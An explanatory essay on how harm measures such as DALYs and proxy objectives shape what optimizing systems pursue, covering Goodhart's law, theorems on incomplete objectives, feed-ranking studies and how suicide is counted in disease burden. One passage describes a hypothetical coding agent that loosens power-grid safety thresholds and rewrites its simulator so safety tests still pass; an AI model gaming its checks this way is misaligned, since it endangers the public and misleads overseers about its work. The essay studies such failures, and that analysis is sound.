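# How the choice of measurable harms shapes what AI systems optimize and ignore

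## What a harm measure is and how a system optimizes it

A harm measure is a rule that turns specified kinds of harm into a number, so that people can compare harms or program a machine to reduce the total. Public health researchers have ranked diseases this way since the 1990s. AI systems that optimize also need a number, because a computer can only optimize a goal that someone has expressed in a form it can calculate with. But the things people care about are rarely easy to count.

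YouTube's video recommender is a simple case. It used to treat a click as a strong sign that a viewer would like a video. By 2011 the company had learned that people also click on videos that disappoint them. A tennis fan looking for footage of a Wimbledon match might click on a promising thumbnail, find someone in a bedroom talking about the match, and go back to try another video, then another. Each of those clicks still counted in the video's favor. In 2012 the company added watch time as a signal, and views immediately fell by 20%. But people stay up late watching videos they later regret, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counted as "valued" only the time they spent on videos they gave four or five. Most viewers never fill in such a survey, so a machine learning model predicts their answers.

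YouTube was trying to measure a benefit, but people who measure harm face the same problem, and their work has four steps. They list the kinds of harm that will count. They count the cases of each kind. They give each kind a weight, which sets how bad one case is compared with a case of something else. Then a person or a system tries to make the weighted total as small as possible. In symbols, the total harm $H$ that follows from an action $a$ is

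$$H(a)=\sum_{k\in L} w_k\,n_k(a)$$

where $L$ is the list of harms, $n_k(a)$ is the number of cases of harm $k$ if someone takes action $a$, and $w_k$ is the weight of one case. Optimizing means looking for the action with the lowest $H$.

### The disability-adjusted life year

The best-developed harm measure of this type is probably the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. People can lose healthy years by dying early or by living in poor health, so the DALY has two parts:

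$$\text{DALY} = \text{YLL} + \text{YLD}$$

YLL, or years of life lost, is the number of deaths multiplied by the remaining life expectancy at the age of death. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* that it is a mistake to subtract the age at death from life expectancy at birth instead. In a country where life expectancy at birth is 75, that method would count the death of an 80-year-old as a gain of five years. For global comparisons, researchers use one standard table, which gives for each age the longest remaining life expectancy on record in any country. A death at 40 then counts as the same number of years lost everywhere, whereas local tables would make it count for less in a poor country than in a rich one.

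YLD, or years lived with disability, is the number of cases multiplied by a disability weight. "Disability" here means any loss of health, including a bout of flu. The weight ranges from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (a loss equivalent to death). Researchers now derive the weights by asking members of the public which of two described people is healthier. If the condition lasts less than a year, the analyst also multiplies by the fraction of the year it lasts. A ten-day illness with a weight of 0.1 that strikes 1,000 people therefore adds only about 2.7 DALYs.

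The DALY first appeared in 1993, in the World Bank's *World Development Report*, as the unit of the first Global Burden of Disease study (GBD). The GBD is a recurring program that estimates health loss by cause, place, age and sex. In 2007 the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation funded a new round under the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington. The institute still coordinates the study. The World Health Organization, the UN and public health agencies use DALYs to describe population health. Economists use them to compare spending options by the cost of each DALY averted, mostly for low- and lower-middle-income countries.

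*Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (GBD 2023 collaborators, 2025) estimates disease and injury burden in 204 countries and territories from more than 120,000 data sources. It puts the world's total loss in 2023 at 2.80 billion DALYs, with an uncertainty range from 2.57 to 3.08 billion. The list of causes changes from round to round. A Scientific Council approves additions based partly on a cause's relevance to policy and whether data exist. This round was the first to report Crohn's disease and electrocution separately.

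### Two diseases and one weight

Two hypothetical diseases show how much a disability weight can affect a ranking. Disease A kills 10 people in a year, each with 30 years of life expectancy left, and kills them so quickly that their time spent ill is negligible. Its burden is 10 × 30 = 300 DALYs, all YLL. Disease B kills nobody but leaves 1,000 people ill for a year at a disability weight of 0.2. Its burden is 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 DALYs, all YLD, so Disease A ranks first.

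Suppose a new survey then raises Disease B's weight to 0.4. Its burden becomes 400 DALYs and it overtakes Disease A, even though the same 10 people have died and the same 1,000 are exactly as ill as before. The two diseases tie when Disease B's weight is 0.3, so the ranking depends on which side of 0.3 the weight falls.

The ranking determines which disease gets funded. Suppose a health ministry has $3 million, enough to eliminate either disease but not both. Averting one DALY costs $10,000 for Disease A. For Disease B, it costs $15,000 at the lower weight and $7,500 at the higher one. A ministry that averts the most DALYs for its money will fund Disease A at the lower weight, leaving 1,000 people ill with Disease B. At the higher weight, it will fund Disease B and let 10 people die of Disease A.

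This is uncomfortable, but a ministry that refused to set a weight and counted only deaths would in effect give Disease B a weight of zero, and no number of sick people could move it up the ranking. A large part of the DALY's purpose was to put illness on the same scale as death.

Turner and colleagues note that ministry officials consider more than DALYs, including whether a program is feasible, ethical and acceptable to the public. An official can also overrule a result that seems absurd, whereas software that acts on the DALY total will follow it regardless unless its designers have built in a check.

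### When a machine acts on the total

The number that a designer sets a system to make as large or as small as possible is the system's objective. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, describe machine learning of every kind as a problem of this form, which in its simplest version looks like

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}(f_\theta)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $\theta$ is its adjustable internal numbers (often billions of them), and $\mathcal{L}$ is a score for how badly the model does. Optimization is the search for the $\theta$ with the lowest score. A training program changes the numbers a little at a time, in whatever direction lowers the score. A harm that doesn't change $\mathcal{L}$ therefore has no effect on the search. The same is true when designers maximize a reward instead of minimizing a penalty.

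Designers can rarely write down what they want as a formula, so they tell the system to optimize a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. Clicks and watch time were both proxy objectives. Maier and colleagues add that even a perfect objective would not produce a perfect system, because models have limited capacity, they learn from a finite sample of the world, and the search stops before it reaches the best possible score. These problems are separate from what the objective contains.

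Most social media feeds rank posts by a proxy objective, predicted engagement, meaning the likes, replies and reposts that a post will probably draw from a particular user. "Engagement is easy to measure," the computer scientist Ziv Epstein says in Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026). The feed's score has the same form as the formula for $H$, with a list of interactions, a predicted amount of each, and weights. X, formerly Twitter, has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted "favorite", according to code the company published in 2023.

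Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked whether X's feed matches what users say they care about. They surveyed 715 American users of X on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, and collected their feeds through a browser extension. A language model then labeled the values expressed in each post. Posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow matched their own values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.302 (1 is perfect agreement and −1 is perfect opposition). For posts that the algorithm pushed up the feed, the correlation was −0.150, a weak relationship in the opposite direction.

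Replies may explain part of this pattern. They made up only 6.8% of users' interactions, and they matched users' values less well than favorites and reposts did, probably because people often reply to argue. If so, weighting replies heavily would fill the feed with posts that people want to argue with. Epstein and colleagues note that they have not tested this mechanism causally. The pattern was also much stronger for Democrats, and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

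Better causal evidence comes from an experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network where outside researchers can build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Compared with a feed that showed the newest posts first, a feed ranked by engagement contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Because outrage draws engagement, the ranking promoted it, though the team had not built the feed to do so.

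The third feed ranked toxic posts lower, along with posts from the small number of people who post constantly. After the election, its users reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. Bluesky's users lean left and the study lasted only two months, so the results may not hold on other platforms. Still, the experiment gives little support to the idea that a feed needs outrage for people to like it.

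### Goodhart's law

This kind of failure is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original version, in which an observed statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it "for control purposes." The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

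A proxy can correlate well with a goal and still fail when a system optimizes it, because the highest scores can come from the few cases where the proxy is misleading. For example, suppose clicks track how much viewers enjoy 98 out of 100 videos. The other two have misleading thumbnails and get the most clicks but the least enjoyment. Clicks and enjoyment could still correlate quite well across all 100 videos, so an analyst who checked the correlation might approve clicks as a measure. But a recommender that looks for the most-clicked video will always pick one of the two with misleading thumbnails.

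*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the same point formally. Let $M$ be the proxy, $V$ the thing people value, and $\pi$ a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. In general,

$$\pi^\star \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[M]\ \not\Rightarrow\ \pi^\star \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[V]$$

The policy that does best on the proxy may not do best on what people value, even when the two were correlated in past data.

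Researchers disagree about how often the gap between proxy and goal turns into a disaster. Maier and colleagues argue that under strong optimization, disaster is plausibly the default. Past some point, they say, raising the proxy further makes things worse by the developer's own standards, and nobody can locate that point in advance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the more cautious claim that some proxies remain reliable under strong optimization, and that the outcome depends on the measure, the available choices and the setting. A proxy and a goal moved together in one small case at YouTube. When the company demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. The cautious view fits recommenders better, but their record cannot settle what would happen with the systems that worry Maier and colleagues, which would be far more capable and under far more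 optimization pressure.

### Three faults in a measure

Goodhart's law describes what optimization does to a measure. A measure can also be wrong before anyone optimizes it, and people often confuse three different faults. If we now assume that 0.4 is the right weight for Disease B in the earlier example, its true burden is 400 DALYs, compared with 300 for Disease A.

| Condition of the measure | Recorded cases of B | Weight of B | DALYs for B | Ranked first |
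|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1,000 | 0.4 | 400 | B |
| B is off the list | none | none | 0 | A |
| B is listed but undercounted | 500 | 0.4 | 200 | A |
| B is counted but badly weighted | 1,000 | 0.2 | 200 | A |

Each fault puts Disease A first, but the faults need different repairs. If Disease B is not on the list, collecting more data on the listed diseases will not help, and relieving Disease B cannot improve the score. Researchers have proved that, under some conditions, optimization makes the omitted quantity worse.

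An undercount is a factual error that a better survey can expose. Until one is done, the undercount can create perverse incentives. If clinics supply the case numbers, a ministry could lower the recorded burden of Disease B by closing clinics.

A faulty weight is harder to identify, because people can agree on every fact about an illness and still disagree about how bad it is. Turner and colleagues report such a dispute over the weight for blindness. Critics consider it too low because the GBD now measures lost health and leaves out wider losses of well-being. Those who think a health measure should cover only health may see no fault in this.

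The total alone does not show whether the count or the weight is wrong. In the table, counting half the cases and halving the weight both give 200 DALYs, so a patients' group that saw only that figure could spend years campaigning for better data when the weight was the problem. Similarly, if X cut the weight on replies, its feed might give users less to argue about, but the score would still not include outrage.

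## Why optimizing a partial measure worsens what it leaves out

Leaving a harm out of a measure makes it worse once a system optimizes the measured items and these compete with the unmeasured ones for something scarce, such as money, staff time or a viewer's attention. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this competition mathematically and proves under what conditions it must lead to a bad outcome.

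In the model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, which a machine can change. The person's utility $U(s)$ rises with each attribute in the state of the world $s=(s_1,\dots,s_L)$, so a harm is a fall in one of them. The machine's proxy objective depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J<L$.

All the attributes draw on one limited resource. A state $s$ is possible only if $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ rises whenever any attribute rises. Once the resource runs out, the machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The machine changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as it can go, and only the proxy ties its behavior to what the person wants.

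### A recommender with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a content recommender. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100:

$$s_A^2+s_B^2+s_C^2+s_D^2\le 100$$

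Because the attributes are squared, each extra unit of an attribute uses more of the budget than the last. Raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the budget, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15.

Ad revenue is easy to measure but community well-being is extremely hard to, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. The feed begins in chronological or random order, with plenty of diversity and well-being. Suppose revenue and engagement quality each start at 1, diversity and well-being each start at 7, and none of them can fall below zero. Suppose also that the system raises revenue and engagement quality at the same rate, while diversity and well-being fall at the same rate.

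| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Highest utility | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Utility back at its starting level | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy score | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the system raises both its proxy score and utility. Beyond (5, 5, 5, 5), the loss of diversity and well-being outweighs each further gain in revenue and engagement, so utility falls. In the final step, the system gives up all the remaining diversity and well-being to raise its score from 14 to 14.14, and utility drops by almost 2. Anyone who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement throughout.

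Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point with a quantity they call sensitivity, which is roughly how much utility a small amount of the resource buys when the machine spends it on a given attribute:

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}=\frac{1}{2s_i}$$

In this example, the value on the right-hand side starts at 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for diversity, so shifting attention toward revenue makes sense. At (5, 5, 5, 5), it is 0.1 for everything. After that, shifting attention toward diversity and well-being would add more value, but the proxy doesn't count them.

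### Why omitted attributes fall to the floor

Theorem 1 states that if the process settles at a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum. To see why, suppose the machine settled with well-being above its minimum. Lowering well-being slightly would free some of the resource, because every attribute uses it. The machine could then use what it freed to increase revenue, which would raise the proxy score. Since a higher score was possible, the machine would not have settled there.

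This does not yet prove that anyone is worse off. If people care only a little about the omitted attributes, or if the floor is comfortable, they may still gain overall. Theorem 2 concerns when the loss outweighs the gain. It rests on the set of states that are affordable and at least as good as some utility level $u$:

$$\{\,s : C(s)\le 0 \ \text{ and }\ U(s)\ge u\,\}$$

Suppose this set is compact for every $u$. Then optimizing any incomplete proxy that increases with the attributes it includes will eventually push utility down to or below any given level, provided the minimum possible value of an omitted attribute is low enough. Conversely, if every such proxy has this effect, the set is compact for every $u$.

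A compact set includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. In this model, that means pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than $u$. The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among feasible states worth at least $u$, which compactness guarantees exists. From there, the machine can still raise its score by lowering an omitted attribute and raising a measured one. Since no feasible state worth at least $u$ scores higher, the new state must be worth less than $u$.

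In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth tests the theorem on a smaller world with two attributes, happiness ($x$) and beauty ($y$). Utility is $x+y$, the budget is $2^x+2^y\le 20$, and the proxy measures only happiness. If beauty cannot fall below zero, the machine ends with happiness at about 4.25 and no beauty, for a utility of about 4.25. The best possible utility is about 6.6. If beauty could instead fall to −10, happiness would rise by only 0.07 and utility would drop to about −5.7. Lowering the floor further would reduce utility without limit, because the machine would keep giving up beauty for ever smaller gains in happiness.

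Neth also gives a case where compactness fails and the proxy does no harm. The budget is $x+y\le 5$, utility is $x+2y$, and the proxy measures only $y$. The machine reduces $x$ to its minimum, but each unit of $y$ it gains is worth twice the unit of $x$ it gives up, so people would have made the same choice.

Neth raises two objections to Theorem 2, and both seem right. First, the theorem shows only that optimizing a proxy would lower utility if the attributes' minimum values were low enough, not that it actually does. In the happiness and beauty example, a society that starts at (2, 2) sees its utility rise from 4 to 4.25. Second, compactness excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can plainly do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth prefers to assume that the best feasible states do not have all the omitted attributes at their minimum.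 Combined with Theorem 1, this assumption shows that the machine misses the best outcome, though not that it leaves people worse off than before.

How low the floor is therefore depends on the situation and can't be derived from the mathematics alone. The floor is fairly high for a dull video feed, since people can close the app. It may be very low for a patient who needs treatment and doesn't get it.

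### A small weight is often much better than none

In the example of the two diseases, omitting Disease B and giving it too low a weight both put Disease A first. Under optimization, the two faults can have quite different effects. Suppose the recommender's proxy includes all four attributes, with the correct weight of 1 on revenue and engagement quality but some other weight on diversity and well-being. The machine then ends here:

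| Weight on diversity and well-being | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 0.1 | 7.04 | 0.70 | 15.5 |
| 0.2 | 6.93 | 1.39 | 16.6 |
| 0.5 | 6.32 | 3.16 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Even a weight of 0.2, which undervalues diversity and well-being by a factor of five, leaves users slightly better off than at the start, with a utility of 16.6, whereas a weight of zero leaves them clearly worse off. When well-being is close to zero, adding a little uses hardly any of the budget, so a small reward is enough to make the machine provide some.

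That depends on the curved budget, however. Suppose instead that $x$ and $y$ can add up to at most 10, as when both are bought at the same price from a fixed sum of money. If the proxy is $x+0.2y$, every unit moved from $y$ to $x$ raises the score by 0.8, so the machine ends at (10, 0), as it would if the proxy left out $y$. The health ministry that could fund only one disease faced a choice of this kind, which is why changing Disease B's weight either had no effect or reversed the decision.

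Optimizing a measure can lead to bad outcomes even when the measure includes everything people care about. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. Suppose people would hate even one of the states where the machine cannot raise one attribute without lowering another. Then some proxy that includes every attribute leads to that state. In the paper's example, a restaurant system's proxy includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but the system sacrifices satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

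The recommender can go wrong in the same way. With a weight of 1 on revenue and 0.01 on each of the other three attributes, it ends at a utility of about 10.3, below the 14.1 it reached when it ignored two attributes completely. Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist but do not estimate how likely a designer is to end up with one, and they describe some of the worst ones as unnatural.

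### Paying workers for the tasks employers can measure

Economists had described this problem in employment contracts thirty years earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer cannot measure. They had in mind the American dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills that the test measured.

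Their clearest result concerns a home remodeling contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no care is worth nothing. The contractor enjoys working up to a point and finds an hour spent on speed as tiring as an hour spent on care. Any bonus for speed, however small, then leads the contractor to spend every hour on speed, and the job becomes worthless. With a fixed wage, the contractor has no reason to favor either task and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks. The homeowner therefore does best to offer no bonus for speed, despite valuing it and being able to measure it.

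This model is stylized, and few real workers would stop taking any care just to earn a tiny bonus. But it fits some facts that are hard to explain with simpler theories of pay. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that companies avoided such bonuses so that managers would not neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure.

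A fixed wage works because people do some useful work without a bonus. The machine in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would do none if its designers removed the proxy, because nothing else directs it.

### Four types of Goodhart failure

Competition for a resource is only one way a proxy can fail. Manheim and Garrabrant sort cases of Goodhart's law into four types. The mildest, regressional, occurs whenever a proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidate is probably good but probably not the best, and a coach who knows this can allow for it.

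Extremal failure is harder to foresee. It happens when optimization pushes the world outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. The four-attribute recommender fails this way because utility rises with the proxy until the score reaches 10, then falls.

In a causal failure, the proxy and the goal are correlated only because something else drives both, so raising the proxy doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a model that grades answers. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so the grader may learn to reward length, and padding an answer then raises its score without making the answer better. Finally, in an adversarial failure, someone deliberately games the measure.

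A single target can lead to both gaming and the neglect of unmeasured services. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes how English hospitals responded to a target for emergency waiting times in the 2000s. Some hospitals gamed the target by making patients wait in queues of ambulances, or by putting stretchers in hallways and counting them as beds. Others canceled scheduled operations to move staff to the emergency room. This is the trade in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because the hospital improves the measured service with resources from one that the target left out. Official figures showed 90% of patients seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they were seen that quickly.

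Thomas and Uminsky argue that AI heightens these risks because training a model means turning a measure into a target. They also point out that clicks and quarterly earnings are easy to count, while trust and reputation change slowly and for many reasons. Slow, diffuse harms are therefore the most likely to be left out of a measure. The American bank Wells Fargo, for example, treated sales of additional products to existing customers as a sign of lasting relationships. It put intense pressure on its staff to sell more, and employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts.

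Something went wrong in all of these cases, so they cannot show how often metrics fail. They also do not justify giving up on measurement. "I am not opposed to metrics," Thomas (2019) wrote in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, an earlier version of the argument.

How badly a proxy fails depends partly on its rare, extreme errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats the proxy as the goal plus an error. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the highest scores come mostly from error, as with the two misleading thumbnails among 100 videos. Optimizing the proxy further is then either useless (a "weak" Goodhart's law) or harmful (a "strong" one).

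Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, describe a benign version of the law, in which the goal keeps rising with the proxy even though the correlation between them fades among the top scores. This happens when the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error. If the goal and the error are independent and the goal has twice the variance, the goal still rises by about two-thirds of a point for each extra point of proxy score, even when that score is very high.

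In another constructed case, large errors in the measure come with low values of the goal, so optimization drives the goal to its minimum. Leaving a good out of the measure can create this link, because a system that raises its score by depleting that good increases the error and lowers the goal at the same time. In practice, designers observe neither the goal nor the error, so they can rarely tell in advance which case they face.

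### How much a designer would have to specify

If incomplete objectives are dangerous, it is natural to ask how complete one would have to be. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to answer this in bits of information. They study objectives that score a machine only on outcomes and that stay fixed once the machine starts to act. Their main result is a lower bound, which in simplified notation is

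$$I \ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\varepsilon)\big)$$

Here $I$ is the information the proxy carries about what the designer wants, and $V^\dagger$ is the lowest performance that counts as safe. The small number $\varepsilon$ is roughly how well a highly capable machine would do if it optimized a random objective. The function $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart $V^\dagger$ and $\varepsilon$ are and grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The chance that a capable machine could bring about any particular outcome is $p$. When $p$ is tiny, the designer has to describe a great many safe outcomes, because most of them will be unreachable.

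Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs a power grid's software, with an objective that rewards fewer outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that start when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer could forbid this trick, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are far too many others to list. An incompetent agent would be safer because it would be unlikely to get its code accepted.

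This result adds to the earlier theorems a lower limit on how much information designers must convey, whatever method they use. But the limit depends heavily on the numbers assumed. Suppose every outcome is either safe or unsafe, one in a thousand is safe, any given outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, and the designer wants at least an even chance of safety. The limit is then about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, less than the size of many photographs. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive figures by supposing that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the designer would need millions or billions of outcomes.

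The basic theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. This is a strange assumption about human values, since a person who objects to one blackout presumably objects to most of them. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and extend the proof to groups of similar outcomes. They argue that the requirement would still be very large, but leave a fuller treatment to later work. Their result supports the claim that capable machines need detailed objectives more strongly than the claim that designers could never supply the detail.

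### When omission does little damage

Omission is fairly harmless when the omitted good rises with the measured one. Watch time and the quality of YouTube's recommendations moved together in this way when the company demoted tabloid-style videos. Holmstrom and Milgrom work out what this means for a teacher whose employer can measure basic skills but not higher-order thinking. The best bonus for basic skills has the same sign as

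$$B_1-B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. $C_{12}$ is how much extra work on one makes extra work on the other more burdensome, and $C_{22}$ is how fast the burden of teaching higher-order thinking grows. If teaching one makes it easier to teach the other, $C_{12}$ is negative and the employer should reward test scores more strongly. If the two compete, the bonus should be smaller, and it can even be negative.

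Omission also does less damage when the goods do not compete for resources. The proof of Theorem 1 works only if the machine gains something by lowering the omitted attribute. If diversity and revenue drew on separate budgets, cutting diversity would free nothing for revenue, so the machine would gain nothing by cutting it. Employers can sometimes create this kind of separation. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, so that a bonus for the first worker takes no effort away from the second worker's tasks. Spare resources can have a similar effect for a time. The society that started at (2, 2) in Neth's example had used only 8 of its 20 units, which is partly why it ended up better off.

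A high floor also limits the loss. If a rule kept the recommender's diversity and well-being from falling below 3, optimizing the same two-attribute proxy would produce a utility of 18.8, close to the best possible 20.

Weak optimization may be the most common reason bad proxies cause little trouble. In the example, the recommender can reach 99% of its maximum score before users are worse off than when it started. Marklund and colleagues prove a related result they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, optimizing even a proxy with very little information can improve on the starting point, as long as the optimization is limited. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites experiments that show the same pattern in language models, where stronger optimization of a proxy first improved performance on a more trusted measure and then reduced it.

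The 99% figure assumes that the machine gives up diversity and well-being only as fast as it needs to. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a wasteful machine could destroy much of an omitted attribute for a negligible gain, and then the only safe choice is to switch the machine off immediately. They also prove that utility can rise if the machine leaves the omitted attributes alone or if people keep updating the proxy, though both remedies need strong assumptions. Stopping in time is difficult because the recommender's proxy score doesn't show that anything changed at 10.

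## Which losses are put on the list

The recommender in the four-attribute example neglected diversity and well-being because its designers left them out of the proxy. The researchers who run the GBD make the same kind of decision on a much larger scale, since a loss that fits none of the causes on their list is not counted in the world's total DALYs.

The causes form a hierarchy. One level has 22 broad groups, such as cardiovascular diseases and mental disorders, and the most detailed level has 304 entries, such as bulimia. The categories do not overlap, and each death is assigned to a single underlying cause. If a man who has had schizophrenia for 20 years dies of a heart attack at 50, his years of illness count as years lived with disability (YLD) for mental disorders. The years he lost by dying early all count under cardiovascular disease, even if schizophrenia helped to cause the heart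 attack.

If researchers entered his death under both causes, the deaths on the list would outnumber the people who had died. But *Association of Specific Mental Disorders With Premature Mortality in the Danish Population*, which applied this one-cause rule to Danish health registers covering more than 6.9 million people, warns that the rule may hide the part mental disorders play in early death.

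Illnesses can overlap too. When someone has several conditions with weights $w_s$, GBD researchers calculate the combined loss as

$$1-\prod_{s}(1-w_s)$$

If a person has two conditions weighted 0.2 and 0.3, the combined weight is therefore 0.44 rather than 0.5, and the researchers divide the 0.44 between the two conditions.

### Where suicide is counted

The one-cause rule strongly affects the measured burden of mental disorders. The GBD 2023 Mental Disorder Collaborators (2026), in *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023*, estimate that 1.17 billion people had a mental disorder in 2023. These disorders caused 171 million YLDs (uncertainty range 127 to 228 million) but only 13,300 YLLs, all from 237 deaths from anorexia nervosa. On these figures, early death accounts for less than 0.01% of the harm of mental disorders.

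The Global Burden of Disease study attributes only 237 deaths a year to mental illness, because anorexia is the only mental disorder its researchers accept as an underlying cause of death. They classify suicides as injuries. *Estimating the risk of suicide associated with mental disorders* reports nearly 800,000 suicides a year.

Each suicide therefore adds to the world's total DALYs, but not to the entry for mental disorders. This matters when people make decisions by comparing entries. A government that set budgets in proportion to each cause group's DALYs would give mental health services nothing for the suicides they could prevent. It could count those suicides, whichever cause group they were filed under, if it instead estimated how each program would change the total and knew how many suicides treatment prevents.

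### Attempts to move the losses

Some researchers have tried to work out how much of the loss from suicide belongs to mental disorders. The usual method estimates the fraction of deaths that would not have happened without the disorder:

$$\frac{p\,(RR-1)}{1+p\,(RR-1)}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the population with the disorder, and $RR$ is how many times more likely people with the disorder are to die by suicide than people without it. *The Burden Attributable to Mental and Substance Use Disorders as Risk Factors* (Ferrari, Norman and colleagues, 2014) puts $RR$ at about 20 for major depression, with an uncertainty range of 9.5 to 41.7. If 3% of a population has major depression, the formula attributes 36% of its suicides to the illness.

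Ferrari and colleagues also capped the share of suicides they could attribute to mental and substance use disorders combined. They based the cap on psychological autopsies, in which researchers interview people who knew the dead person and check hospital and police records. In China, India and Taiwan, these studies linked 68% of suicides to a disorder, compared with 85% elsewhere. Impulsive self-harm by people with no disorder is more often fatal in those three places.

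Ferrari and colleagues attributed 22.5 million of the 36.2 million DALYs from suicide in 2010 to mental and substance use disorders. This raised the disorders' share of all DALYs from 7.4% to 8.3% and their rank among cause groups from fifth to third.

*Estimating the True Global Burden of Mental Illness* (Vigo, Thornicroft and Atun, 2016) argues that the GBD defines mental illness too narrowly, and counts several other losses as part of its burden. The steps below are cumulative and use figures for 2013.

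| What counts as mental illness | Share of world DALYs | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| The GBD's own list | 7.07% | 5th |
| Adding dementias, epilepsy, migraine and tension headaches | 9.80% | 3rd |
| Adding all suicide and self-harm | 11.23% | 2nd |
| Adding some chronic pain | 13.03% | 2nd |

The last step moves a third of the burden of musculoskeletal disorders to mental illness, to account for pain with no clear physical source. This brings mental illness almost level with cardiovascular disease, at 13.46%, though none of the steps changed how many people were ill or died. Suicide accounts for only about a quarter of the increase. Nearly half comes from moving the neurological disorders, and it is hard to say that the GBD "underestimated" mental illness merely because it classed epilepsy and migraine separately.

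Harvey Whiteford, Alize Ferrari and Theo Vos, who have worked on the GBD, replied that attributing every suicide to mental disorders overestimates the deaths those disorders cause. Arias, Saxena and Verguet (2022), in *Quantifying the global burden of mental disorders and their economic value*, agreed, so they attributed only an estimated fraction of suicides. But they also added a share of the deaths from chronic diseases such as heart disease, because people with mental disorders die at 2.2 times the rate of people without them.

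The GBD's list attributes 125 million DALYs to mental disorders in 2019. That total rises to 321 million under Vigo and colleagues' rules and to 418 million, or 16% of all DALYs worldwide, under Arias and colleagues' rules. If a DALY is worth one year's GDP per person, the annual cost of mental illness is $1.4 trillion under the GBD's list and $4.7 trillion under Arias and colleagues' rules.

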